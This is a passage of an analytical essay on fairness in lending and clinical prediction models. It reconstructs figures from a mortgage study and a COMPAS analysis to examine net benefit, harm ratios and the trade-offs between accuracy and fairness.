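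*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold of 1.5% for lung-cancer scans, taken from screening programmes in Britain and the United States. This threshold implies that missing a cancer is about 66 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, which supports Buijsman's expectation for the decision to scan someone. The ratio for starting chemotherapy would be very different, because unnecessary chemotherapy does far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

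Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also show that net benefit can mislead when used to compare groups. If doctors treat nobody, the net benefit is zero in every group, even though a group with more disease is worse off. This is because the standard formula leaves out how healthy each group is to begin with. The omission doesn't affect a comparison of two models on the same people, since their initial health is the same under both. To compare groups, the researchers add initial health back into the formula.

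One test of this measure used a model for referring people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme, with records of 477,558 people in Britain. A group in which nobody had diabetes would score 10,000. With no programme, white people scored 9,801 and Asian people 9,380. A model that included ethnicity among its predictors raised the scores to 9,808 and 9,435, which helped both groups and narrowed the gap by 48 points. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but made both groups worse off. A lender that looked only at the gap between groups could likewise choose a model that narrows it while harming both.

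### From the measure to a model

A lender that wants to maximise net effect could train its model in the usual way and then approve everyone whose estimated chance of repayment is above break-even. Elkan recommends this approach for any decision in which one error costs more than another, but it requires accurate probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and decline a biopsy. A lending model that overestimates repayment in one group would lead the lender to approve people in that group whose true chance of repayment is below break-even.

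Another approach is to train the model to maximize net benefit. Standard training methods need a quantity that changes gradually as the model changes, so Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) developed a smooth version of net benefit in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*.

Building fairness into training seems less promising in medicine. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Pfohl and colleagues compared healthcare models trained to do well for the worst-served group with ordinary models whose thresholds were adjusted afterwards. Training for fairness typically didn't increase net benefit, and the researchers advised adjusting the thresholds instead.

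### Borrowers who gain and lose different amounts

The measure so far counts every repaid loan as equally good and every default as equally bad. But a car loan that lets someone keep a job is worth more than one that pays for a newer car, and a default does less damage to a family with savings. When gains and losses vary by applicant, the net effect is the total gain to approved applicants who repay minus the total loss to those who default, and each applicant has their own break-even chance.

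Differences in how much borrowers gain can change which model is better. Suppose the harm ratio is 2 and Model B approves everyone Model A does plus 200 more people, of whom 80 repay and 120 default. If those 80 gain three times as much as other borrowers, their total gain of 240 equals the harm from the 120 extra defaults, and both models score 340. If they gain even more, Model B is better, although the numbers of repaid loans and defaults haven't changed. Averages taken from a lender's existing borrowers could therefore mislead, because people who gain access under a new model may have more to gain or more to lose.

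Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, rewrite the usual fairness measures to allow for such differences. They replace approval with welfare, meaning how good or bad a decision turns out for the person. Their version of demographic parity requires the same share of each group to reach a minimum level of welfare. Their version of equal opportunity applies the same test only to people for whom some possible decision would be good for both them and the decision-maker.

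The second definition is meant for cases where a decision changes the outcome. For example, some people convicted of a crime might reoffend only if a judge detains them. If the judge detains them and they reoffend, the record makes them look dangerous. Blandin and Kash's version still counts them among the people who should have gone free, while the ordinary measure does not.

The researchers tested the first definition on the German credit data, comparing men and women. They compared decision trees with support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates good risks from bad, and also trained a version of each on data adjusted for fairness. The support vector machines were more accurate and did better on both demographic parity and equal opportunity as ordinarily defined, so a lender using those measures would have chosen them.

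The result changed when Blandin and Kash used the dataset's cost table, which assigns 5 to a default and 1 to a wrongful denial. The less accurate decision trees then had lower costs. They also did better on the welfare version of demographic parity, because they produced fewer defaults and spread them more evenly between men and women. A lender that cared about cost but still measured fairness by approvals would have seen a trade-off between cost and fairness, which disappeared when both were measured by cost.

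For the same applicants, a lower cost in this table means a higher net effect at a harm ratio of 5, so the decision trees leave applicants as a whole better off if 5 is the right ratio for borrowers. I doubt that it is, because the 5 represents the bank's lost principal. Blandin and Kash assume that lenders and applicants have the same incentives and therefore the same costs.

Their fairness result is weaker evidence about welfare. With the minimum level of welfare they chose, everyone who doesn't default counts as having a good outcome, even people the lender wrongly turned down, so a lender that denied every applicant would get a perfect score.

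Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, go further and propose maximising welfare itself. A lender first decides how much each outcome is worth to each applicant, then chooses how to combine these values into a single total, for instance by adding them up or by giving extra weight to the worst-off applicants. A computer then looks for the loan decisions with the highest total. The method can allow for the possibility that a loan may do more for a poorer applicant, and can include limits such as the bank's budget.

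Chen and Hooker's mortgage example shows how much the result depends on the values someone chooses. In one version, a loan is worth its full amount to a borrower who repays and nothing to one who defaults. This makes the harm ratio 0, so no loan can leave a borrower worse off, even though they call defaults "devastating to home buyers".

In another version, they give each outcome a score:

| | Approved | Denied | Effect of approval |
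|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Would default | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

They gave a default the lowest score because they considered it worse than a missed approval. But compared with a denial, a default lowers the score by as much as a repaid loan raises it, so the harm ratio is 1. To make defaults weigh more than repaid loans, they would have had to widen the gap in the second row.

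Chen and Hooker tested both versions on the German credit data, treating good risks as people who would repay. They mainly reported how their method changed the gaps between younger and older applicants, which shrank when they gave more weight to people who were badly off. Their figures for the ordinary model are enough to calculate its net effect. Of every 100 applicants under 35, it approved about 53 who would repay and 17 who would default. Of every 100 older applicants, it approved about 69 who would repay and 13 who would default. Compared with no lending, its approvals therefore help the younger group only if the harm ratio is below about 3.1, and the older group only if it is below about 5.3. Between those values, it helps older applicants but harms younger ones.

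### Should machine learning maximise welfare?

Some computer scientists want to apply this idea to machine learning more generally. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue that developers who maximise accuracy are making a choice about welfare, because they treat everyone as gaining equally from a correct prediction. In lending, this assumption would mean that turning down someone who would default does as much good as approving someone who would repay, which is the harm ratio of 1 again.

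Better prediction can solve part of the problem. A model that approved exactly the 600 people who would repay would have the highest possible net effect at any harm ratio, as long as all borrowers gained the same amount. But if the lender has money for only 400 loans and some of the 600 would gain much more than others, even perfect predictions of repayment won't show who should get the loans. Rosenfeld and Xu think this kind of scarcity will remain however good predictions become, though they acknowledge that they may be wrong.

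Finding out who would gain most is difficult because people have a reason to exaggerate. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, propose an auction in which people bid for a correct prediction about themselves. The training process gives more weight to higher bidders. Anyone who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would still have won it, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. Only people in the training data pay, and for many common algorithms the number who pay stays below a fixed limit however large the dataset is.

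The auction would be hard to use for loans. It relies on people wanting an accurate prediction, but loan applicants want approval. Someone who will default may want the money as much as someone who will repay, and a poor applicant with a lot to gain may not be able to bid much.

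## The mortgage study behind the argument

To work out the net effect on a group, we need to know how many good and bad approvals the group gets under each model. Buijsman's main lending example, Zou and Khern-am-nuai's *AI and Housing Discrimination* (2022), gives neither number for Black applicants. Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on American mortgage applications, then corrected it so that Black applicants and everyone else had almost the same approval rate. The correction more than doubled approvals of Black applicants and more than quadrupled false positives across all applicants.

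The missing numbers follow from the study's published figures by simple algebra. They show that most of the extra approvals went to people whom lenders had turned down. Which model is better for those people depends on whether they would have repaid, which these numbers don't measure.

### The data and the two models

The applications come from the 2019 records that lenders disclosed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, the law under which Lee and Floridi's data was also disclosed. After cleaning the data, Zou and Khern-am-nuai had 2,861,627 applications. Each record contains the lender's decision, the applicant's race and 25 other facts, such as the loan amount, the property value and the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood. The records do not include repayment, so here too the label is the lender's decision, and accuracy means agreement with that decision.

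The researchers compared 219,601 Black applicants with everybody else. The second group includes the 21% of applicants who did not state their race, so it probably contains some Black applicants too. Lenders had approved 18.1% of applications from the first group and 39.6% from the second. (A table in the paper puts the approval rate for Black applicants at 22.14%, but that figure divides approvals by denials instead of by all applications.)

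Zou and Khern-am-nuai first checked whether lenders had treated similar applicants differently. They used several statistical methods to compare Black applicants with others whose recorded circumstances were alike. Black applicants were less likely to get a loan under every method, by about 4 percentage points in one of them.

They then trained logistic regression models on random samples of 10,000 applications. The adverse impact ratio was 46% in the lenders' decisions but only 33% in the models' predictions, so the models widened the gap. One likely reason is that a standard model approves an application only when it estimates a better than even chance that a lender would have approved it. Few applicants reach that threshold in a group where lenders approved fewer than one in five.

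For the correction, the researchers used a method called Exponentiated Gradient from Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness toolkit. It retrains the model repeatedly, changing the weights and labels of past applications to push the predictions towards a chosen fairness requirement, which here was demographic parity. They reported how both models did on 572,326 applications, a fifth of the data:

| | Original model | Corrected model |
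|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, Black applicants | 10.73% | 28.38% |
| Approval rate, other applicants | 28.13% | 29.84% |
| Gap in approval rates | 17.40 points | 1.46 points |
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Other applicants approved | 148,611 | 157,679 |
| Accuracy, everyone | 87.21% | 84.39% |
| Accuracy, Black applicants | 92.59% | 77.88% |
| Accuracy, other applicants | 86.76% | 84.93% |
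| False positives, everyone | 4,551 | 21,039 |

The correction lowers accuracy by less than 3 points overall, but by almost 15 points among Black applicants, who make up under 8% of the test set. A model that denied every Black applicant would have agreed with the lenders 82.1% of the time, making it more accurate than the corrected model by this measure.

### Buijsman's reading

Buijsman points out that false positives rose by 362% and that the average loan to an approved Black applicant fell from $258,250 to $163,820. The smaller loans do not trouble him much, because Black applicants as a group received more money in total, but he is worried about the false positives. Approvals of other applicants hardly changed, so he infers that many of the approved Black applicants, possibly more than half, would end up in debt they could not afford.

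He thought it plausible that the correction had left Black applicants worse off on balance, partly because other researchers had simulated loans under fairness rules and had often found such harm. But he noted that the exact effect is hard to estimate because the study did not report how many false positives were Black applicants.

Which of the two models he favors therefore depends on their net effect on welfare. He adds that the policy must not cost the lender so much that it eventually goes broke, because that would not help the group either.

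### Recovering the figures for Black applicants

Every error in the test is either a false positive, where the model approves an application the lender denied, or a false negative, where the model denies one the lender approved. Accuracy counts both kinds together. The original model made about 3,262 errors on the 44,018 Black applicants, a rate of 7.41%.

The approval counts give the difference between the two kinds of error. The model's approvals are TP + FP, and the lenders' approvals are TP + FN, so subtracting one from the other leaves FP − FN. The model approved 4,722 Black applicants and the lenders had approved 7,895, a difference of −3,173. Adding the sum and the difference and halving the result gives

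FP = (3,262 − 3,173) / 2 ≈ 44.

The corrected model made about 9,737 errors and approved 4,599 more Black applicants than the lenders had, so it made (9,737 + 4,599) / 2 = 7,168 false positives. The rest of the table follows by subtraction. Zou and Khern-am-nuai did not report these numbers, which are calculated from the figures in their paper.

| Black applicants | Original model | Corrected model | Change |
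|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves, lender had approved (TP) | 4,678 | 5,326 | +648 |
| Model approves, lender had denied (FP) | 44 | 7,168 | +7,124 |
| Model denies, lender had approved (FN) | 3,217 | 2,569 | −648 |
| Model denies, lender had denied (TN) | 36,079 | 28,955 | −7,124 |
| False positives as a share of approvals | 1% | 57% | |

The published totals provide a check. For the other 528,308 applicants, the same method gives about 4,515 false positives with the original model and 13,883 with the corrected one. Adding the two groups gives 4,559 and 21,051, compared with published totals of 4,551 and 21,039. The paper rounds its accuracies to two decimal places, which is enough to explain the differences of 8 and 12. The figures for Black applicants should be right to within one or two people because that group is much smaller.

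Buijsman's guess of more than half was correct as arithmetic. Of the 7,772 additional approvals, about 92% went to applicants whom lenders had denied.

He was less accurate about which applicants the errors affected. Other applicants received 9,364 of the 16,488 extra false positives, or 57%. They are a much larger group, so the change affected fewer than 2% of them, compared with 16% of Black applicants. Approvals of other applicants rose 6% overall, with the corrected model approving 9,364 more of the applications that lenders had denied and 296 fewer of those that lenders had approved.

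The reconstruction also shows how the correction affected the other two fairness measures, with the lenders' decisions standing in for repayment:

| Share that the model approves | Original, Black | Original, others | Corrected, Black | Corrected, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of applications that lenders had approved | 59.3% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 68.6% |
| Of applications that lenders had denied | 0.1% | 1.4% | 19.8% | 4.4% |

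The first row corresponds to equal opportunity, where the gap shrank from 9.5 points to about 1, although the researchers had asked only for equal approval rates. The second row corresponds to predictive equality, where the gap grew from about 1 point to 15. Buijsman recommends watching predictive equality in lending. A lender that watched equal opportunity instead would have considered the correction a success on two of the three fairness measures.

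### What a false positive means here

A false positive in this study is an application that the model approved but a lender had denied. In most discussions of lending, the term means a loan to someone who defaults. Buijsman treats the two as the same when raising a worry about debt, but the data cannot show how far they overlap. Zou and Khern-am-nuai list this among the study's limitations and suggest that future research follow approved applicants to see who defaults.

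Some denials are weak evidence of whether the applicant could have repaid. In *Data Point*, Jo, Liu and colleagues (2020) tabulated the reasons lenders gave in 2019. For Black applicants buying a home, lenders cited an incomplete application in about 8% of denials and a problem with the collateral (the property securing the loan) in about 11%. For Black applicants refinancing, the figures were 15% and 13%. The most common reasons were high debt relative to income and a poor credit history, which do bear on repayment.

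The evidence on discrimination also suggests that most denials reflect risk. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential mortgage records for 2018 and 2019, which include credit scores. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were on average more than 40 points lower than white applicants' scores. Among applicants with similar credit scores, debts, down payments and other recorded risks, the gap in denial rates was about 2 percentage points. The researchers think that risks missing from the records account for part of the remaining gap.

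Studies without credit scores tend to find larger unexplained gaps. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, which uses public records of home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024, reports that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied after accounting for the lender and the applicant's finances. The public records used by Zou and Khern-am-nuai also lack credit scores, so the difference they found between similar applicants may partly reflect differences in credit history.

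The 7,124 extra applicants were therefore not necessarily as safe as the ones lenders had approved. But a cautious lender, such as the hypothetical one in Hardt and colleagues' paper, also rejects people who would probably repay. If a model approves rejected applicants who each have an 80% chance of repaying, every approval counts as a false positive, even though about four in five of the loans would be repaid. Elzayn and colleagues found real cases of such rejections among people who had applied to several lenders.

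The same problem affects the true positives, since lenders sometimes approve people who default. At the 8.3% default rate that Elzayn and colleagues found among Black borrowers, about 390 of the original model's 4,678 true positives would fall seriously behind on their loans. That is almost nine times its 44 false positives, so the false positive count is a poor measure of how many borrowers the model would harm.

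### How many of the extra borrowers would have to repay

Although the data contain no repayments, the reconstructed table shows how many there would need to be. Let q be the share of the 7,124 extra false positives who would repay, and suppose for now that all 648 extra true positives would. Compared with the original model, the correction changes the net effect on Black applicants by

b × (648 + 7,124 × q) − c × 7,124 × (1 − q).

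Setting this to zero gives the break-even share for any harm ratio. The same calculation works for other applicants, for whom false positives rise by 9,364 and true positives fall by 296.

| Harm ratio c/b | Share who must repay, Black applicants | Share who must repay, other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 52% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

If a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good, the corrected model is better for Black applicants as long as more than 64% of the extra false positives would repay. If a default does ten times as much harm, more than 90% would have to repay. The assumption about the 648 true positives makes little difference. If 8.3% of them defaulted, each threshold for Black applicants would rise by less than one percentage point.

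Buijsman's pessimistic conclusion follows if every false positive is a default (q = 0). The group then gains 648 good loans and 7,124 bad ones, so the correction does harm unless a default harms a borrower less than about a tenth as much as a repaid loan benefits one. This assumption is extreme, because it means that lenders in 2019 never turned down a Black applicant who would have repaid.

At the other extreme, if only 8.3% of the extra borrowers defaulted, as in Elzayn and colleagues' data, the correction would help Black applicants at any harm ratio below about 12. That default rate is probably too low, because lenders had judged the denied applicants riskier and because it covers only the first two years. If the extra borrowers defaulted three times as often, the correction would still help at harm ratios below about 3.4.

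Between these extremes, the answer depends on the share who would repay and the harm ratio, neither of which the study measures. A lender could estimate the first by approving a small random sample of the applicants on whom the two models disagree and tracking whether they repay. This would be slow and might harm some borrowers, but a few hundred loans would be enough to tell a repayment rate of 50% from one of 90%.

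The calculation uses net changes. The corrected model may have rejected some Black applicants whom the original model approved and approved others instead, but the published counts would not show this.

### A sample with too many denials

The share of approvals that are false positives also depends on how many denied applications are in the data, and this dataset has unusually many, with 1.77 million denials and 1.09 million approvals. In the official records for the same year, Jo and colleagues counted 15.1 million applications and 9.3 million loans. Lenders denied 82% of the Black applicants in Zou and Khern-am-nuai's data, compared with the 18% that Bhutta and colleagues report for 2018 and 2019. Jo and colleagues found that lenders denied 15.9% of Black applicants buying a home to live in and 32.8% of those refinancing one. Zou and Khern-am-nuai say only that they used standard pre-processing,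 which does not explain the difference.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose lenders would deny 180 of 1,000 Black applicants, and the corrected model still approves 67.5% of the applications that lenders would approve and 19.8% of those they would deny. The model would then approve about 589 people, of whom only 36, or 6%, would be false positives, compared with 57% in the study's data.

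Compared with the original model, the corrected model would approve about 67 more applicants whom lenders would also have approved, and the 36 they would have denied. At a harm ratio of 1, Black applicants would be better off even if all 36 defaulted, provided that nearly all of the 67 repaid.

The 57% describes two models tested on one unusual dataset. A model trained on the real mix of applications would learn to approve far more people, and its error rates would change. These figures are therefore not a forecast for the American market, and it would be wrong to cite the 57% as the share of bad loans that demographic parity produces in mortgage lending.

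### How much more money Black applicants received

Buijsman also writes that the total value of loans to Black applicants was $1,273 million higher under the corrected model, which easily makes up for a $740 million fall in lending to others.

The first figure is too high. It equals the 7,772 additional approvals multiplied by the new average loan of $163,820. That would be right if the average had stayed the same, but it had fallen from $258,250. The change in total lending is the difference between the two totals:

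| | Original model | Corrected model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 4,722 × $258,250 = $1,219 million | 12,494 × $163,820 = $2,047 million | +$827 million |
| Other applicants | 148,611 × $310,750 = $46,181 million | 157,679 × $288,190 = $45,442 million | −$739 million |

Lending to Black applicants therefore rises by about $827 million. This still exceeds the fall in lending to other applicants, but by only $88 million, whereas Buijsman's figures imply a net increase of $533 million. The $88 million is about 0.2% of total lending, which is more than $47 billion.

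The fall in the average loan also doesn't show that anyone was offered a smaller loan. Zou and Khern-am-nuai conclude that Black applicants are more likely to be approved under the corrected model but receive much smaller loans, and Buijsman takes this to mean that individual applicants were worse off. But both models only approve or deny applications, and neither changes the amount anyone asked for, so the average can fall simply because the corrected model approves more small applications.

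Suppose one person applies for $300,000 and another for $100,000. If a model approves both applications instead of only the first, the average approved loan falls by a third, from $300,000 to $200,000, even though the first person still gets $300,000 and the second gets $100,000 instead of nothing.

Something similar probably happened in the study. Black applicants requested $138,735 on average, but the loans that lenders approved for them in the test averaged $221,750, so the denied applications must have been for smaller amounts on average. If the corrected model still approved everyone the original did, the 7,772 additional loans averaged about $106,000. Adding that many smaller loans is enough to produce the whole 36% drop, even if no borrower received less.

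The dollar totals are also less reliable than the counts. For applicants who were not Black, the published averages imply that the loans lenders approved but the original model rejected averaged only about $45,000, assuming that the model's false positives were of average size. The median application in the data was for $155,000. The model may have been especially bad at recognising small loans that lenders would approve, or the published averages may contain an error. An $88 million difference between totals of this size is too small to rely on heavily.

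### Who was worse off?

The paper's results do not establish that the correction leaves Black applicants, white applicants or lenders worse off, although the abstract says all three are.

The evidence that the correction harmed Black applicants is their lower average loan, which does not show that anyone received less. The false positives could be evidence of harm, but only with data on repayment. The paper does not report the correction's results for white applicants separately, because it groups them with everyone else who is not recorded as Black. It says that this group benefits, because its approvals rose by 6%, but the clearest losers are in this group. Its true positives fell by 296, so the corrected model denied at least 296 people, about 0.06% of the group, whom both the lenders and the original model had approved.

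Zou and Khern-am-nuai infer that the extra false positives cost lenders money, because false positives are generally expensive for a bank. They have no figures for profits or losses. The inference is reasonable if lenders had good grounds for most of their denials, but a lender makes money if it approves an applicant it once turned down and that person repays. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, later argued that a biased label can make the drawbacks of fairness look greater than they are.

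In the reconstruction, the correction added 16,488 false positives and 352 true positives across all applicants. As a rough estimate, a lender with the same costs as in Hardt and colleagues and loans of equal size would break even on the extra approvals if about 82% of the false positives repaid. Black borrowers with a harm ratio of 2 would benefit overall at 64%. If the true share lay between those two figures for both groups, the correction would help Black applicants at the lender's expense, and Buijsman's proviso about keeping the lender solvent would become relevant.

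## Whether accuracy and fairness have to conflict

A fairer model may score lower on accuracy without costing the lender money. If the labels used to measure accuracy reflect past discrimination, a model can match them less often and still be better at predicting who will repay. Developers can also build many models that predict about equally well but approve different people, so the first model a lender trains may have an avoidable gap between groups.

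### How a biased label distorts accuracy

Suppose 100 people from a disadvantaged group apply for loans and 60 of them would repay. Past lenders approved 45 of the 60 and turned down everyone else, including 15 people who would have repaid. The label is the lenders' decision. The table compares four models, each of which approves repayers before defaulters and agrees with the lenders as far as it can:

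| People approved | Agreement with past lenders | Accuracy about repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100% | 85% |
| 60 | 85% | 100% |
| 75 | 70% | 85% |
| 90 | 55% | 70% |

The model that approves 60 people makes no mistakes about repayment, but it looks less accurate than the model that copies the lenders when both are scored against the lenders' decisions. The model that approves 75 looks 30 points less accurate than the copy, but it predicts repayment equally well. The model that approves 90 does predict repayment less well than the copy, because its correction is much larger than the lenders' bias.

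Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because labels stand in for things nobody can measure directly. An employer, for example, wants good employees but has data only on whom it hired. A model can therefore predict a label accurately without accurately predicting what the label stands for.

He adds that some fairness measures, such as equal opportunity, are about accuracy, so they cannot conflict with it. This second argument is weaker, because error rates can be equal across groups and still be high. The hypothetical bank that selected 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in every group had equal error rates but could not predict who would repay.

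### The COMPAS analysis

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested the argument on COMPAS, a program that American courts and parole boards use to score how likely a person is to reoffend. They used 60,789 records that the news organisation ProPublica published. They found that Black people received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than other people with similar recorded characteristics.

They then trained a logistic regression model to predict whether COMPAS would rate someone high or low risk. COMPAS rated Black people high risk about 2.1 times as often as others, and the model did so 2.7 times as often. Next they retrained the model to give low-risk ratings to both groups at nearly the same rate (demographic parity). Its agreement with COMPAS fell from 76% to 52.5% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for others.

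That seemingly large loss of accuracy was measured against COMPAS's own score, so Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also checked the models against data on whom the police arrested again within two years. They repeated the test with a model trained for equal error rates (equal opportunity and predictive equality together), which they compared with a separate ordinary model. The accuracies below are calculated from their published counts for 1,244 people.

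| | Ordinary model, first test | Demographic parity | Ordinary model, second test | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people rated low risk, of 621 | 403 | 607 | 325 | 465 |
| Others rated low risk, of 623 | 541 | 614 | 488 | 560 |
| Rated high risk, no new arrest | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Rated low risk, new arrest | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Accuracy about new arrests | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

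The demographic parity model achieves equality by rating 98% of people as low risk. It therefore predicts little more than a rule that rates everyone as low risk, which would have been right 64.5% of the time.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that arrests are also a biased label. They cite estimates that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but only 12.5% of illegal drug users. In their view, the extra errors are desirable if they correct for this bias.

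Compared with the ordinary model, the demographic parity model rates 204 more Black people as low risk, of whom 143 had a new arrest and 61 did not. For the two models to be equally accurate about Black people, arrests would have to be so biased that about 41 of those 143 people (29%) were not dangerous, even if nobody without a new arrest was dangerous.

Whether that is plausible depends on the kind of bias. Many of the 143 may have been arrested for something minor. The label covers any new misdemeanour or felony, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that courts should care about violent crime. But if the bias is mainly that white offenders escape arrest, there are more offenders than the records show, and a model that rates nearly everyone as low risk is even less accurate than it looks. The data do not record who actually offended, so the study cannot settle the question.

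The second test is better evidence that a model can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy, since accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. However, the retrained model only partly equalized error rates. Among people with a new arrest, it still rated 51% of Black people and 72% of others as low risk. The kinds of error it made also changed much more than its accuracy did. It wrongly rated 102 fewer people as high risk, but it rated 110 more people who had a new arrest as low risk. These changes nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure, but few people would consider the two errors equally bad.

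### Does the argument apply to repayment?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply their conclusion to the 2022 mortgage study. They point out that the lender would bear the cost of mistaken approvals, whereas people usually describe mistakes in criminal justice as harming society. They tell lenders not to worry about the loss of accuracy, but their argument depends on the label being racially skewed. They describe that label as similarity to people who repaid past loans, although the study used lenders' decisions as the label.

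The argument is somewhat persuasive for lenders' decisions, since lenders do turn down people who would have repaid, but the size of the bias matters too. After accounting for credit scores and other risks, Bhutta and colleagues found a gap in denial rates of about 2 percentage points, while the correction in the mortgage study removed a gap in approval rates of about 16 points. The two figures come from different data, and the smaller one leaves out discrimination earlier in the process, but they suggest that equal approval rates could correct for much more than lenders' bias.

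The argument is weaker when the label is actual repayment. A wrongful arrest doesn't make someone more dangerous, but someone who defaults because discrimination left their family without savings has still defaulted, and may lose their home. The injustice is a reason to help them, but the loan was risky and a model that predicted the default was correct.

Repayment records can still be misleading. If lenders charged Black borrowers more, some of those borrowers would have defaulted on loans they could have repaid at a fair price, and a model trained on those defaults would underestimate their ability to repay on better terms. The records also have selective labels, since they show repayment only for applicants who received loans. A default label can also be a poor measure of harm, because some borrowers who fall 90 days behind later catch up. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not measure any of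 these effects, so their results give a lender with good repayment data little reason to dismiss a loss of accuracy.

### Searching for a fairer model

The second reason for doubt, which applies even when the label is right, is that two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. A lender can train many models and, among those that predict about equally well, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups.

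In disparate-impact law, such a model is called a less discriminatory alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines it as a model that one can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in approval rates.

The definition refers to expected performance because past data are too easy to fit. A rule could approve exactly the people who repaid in an old dataset and everyone in a new one. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap between groups on the new data, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Developers normally guard against this by testing models on data they did not use for training.

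Laufer and colleagues also worked out when a conflict is mathematically unavoidable. Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, of whom 75 and 57 would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, leaving a gap of 18 points. Closing it takes at least 18 wrong decisions, so no model with equal approval rates can be more than 91% accurate. If both kinds of error count equally, their result reduces to

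highest accuracy with equal approval rates = 1 − (difference in repayment rates × smaller group's share of applicants).

If group B made up only a tenth of applicants, the limit would be 98.2%. Real lending models are rarely that accurate, so Laufer and colleagues think a lender could seldom use this limit to defend a gap.

The limit is weak, though, because it allows rules that no lender could follow. To reach 91% in the example, a lender would need to know who was going to repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the models their result permits may not be available in practice.

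They also proved that deciding whether a fairer model exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, with full information about the applicants, a fast method can get as close as one likes to the smallest possible gap.

### What searches have found

Laufer and colleagues tried a simple search on two datasets, retraining a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the data or with a different random starting point. They picked the version with the smallest gap on one set of data and tested it on another. They measured performance as the share of true positives minus a weighted share of false positives.

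On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000, the search reliably reduced the gap for every type of model. The reduction was 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 points for logistic regression, and 1 point or less for random forests. Performance improved for random forests but got worse for logistic regression.

On the German credit data, the search produced no reliable improvement. The dataset is small, and the gap was small to begin with. The version the search picked had the smallest gap on new data about 1% of the time, as expected from choosing one of 100 models at random. A small lender could have the same problem.

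In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with a less resource-intensive search that compares different types of model. They repeated Lee and Floridi's mortgage study using 2021 data, but kept the same five algorithms and the same imaginary lender with $1 billion.

The gap between Black and white applicants varied widely by algorithm. Among applicants whom lenders had denied, the share that the model also denied differed between the two groups by 5 percentage points for k-nearest neighbours, 6 for logistic regression and 24 for random forest. But among applicants whom the model denied, random forest had the smallest gap in the share that lenders had also denied, at 3 points compared with 14 to 19 for the others.

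These results do not show that a lender can make its decisions fairer without giving something up. Random forest was the most accurate type of model, with median accuracy above 67%. Without race as an input, it had the highest loan total but denied more Black applicants than the other models. Naive Bayes with race as an input denied the fewest Black applicants, but it was the least accurate type of model. Adding race often raised the loan total and lowered denials of Black applicants, but US law generally bars lenders from using race in loan decisions.

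Samad and colleagues also kept Lee and Floridi's assumption that all the lenders' decisions were correct, so the study can't show whether one of the fairer models predicts repayment equally well.

They mention a more promising result from earlier work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group where most of them work. Adjusting mortgage models during training reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, reportedly without making the models less accurate. These reductions are worthwhile, but they leave most of the disparity in place.

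### What remains at the frontier

A search can improve a model only until it reaches the Pareto frontier. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) considered every possible decision rule based on a given set of facts about applicants, including rules that use group membership. They found that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to the applicant's chance of repaying, with a separate threshold for each group.

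The proof starts with a rule that isn't a threshold. Within one group, the lender can shift some approvals between people with different chances of repaying, in proportions that leave the group's average benefit unchanged but increase the lender's gain. It can keep doing this until the rule becomes a threshold.

The position of the frontier therefore depends on how the chances of repayment are spread within each group, what each outcome is worth, and the fairness measure, but not on the training method. A better training algorithm can bring a lender to the frontier, but the lender can move past it only with better information about applicants.

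The groups with 75 and 57 repayers show the difference between this frontier and the earlier limit of 91%. Suppose the lender's data sort applicants into three bands:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 people | 30 people |
| 60% | 30 people | 30 people |
| 30% | 10 people | 40 people |

The most accurate rule approves everyone in the top two bands. The lender can then equalise approvals by denying more people in A or by approving more in B:

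| | Most accurate | Deny 30 more in A | Approve 30 more in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Approved in B | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Expected accuracy | 76% | 73% | 70% |
| Repaid loans in B | 45 | 45 | 54 |
| Defaults in B | 15 | 15 | 36 |

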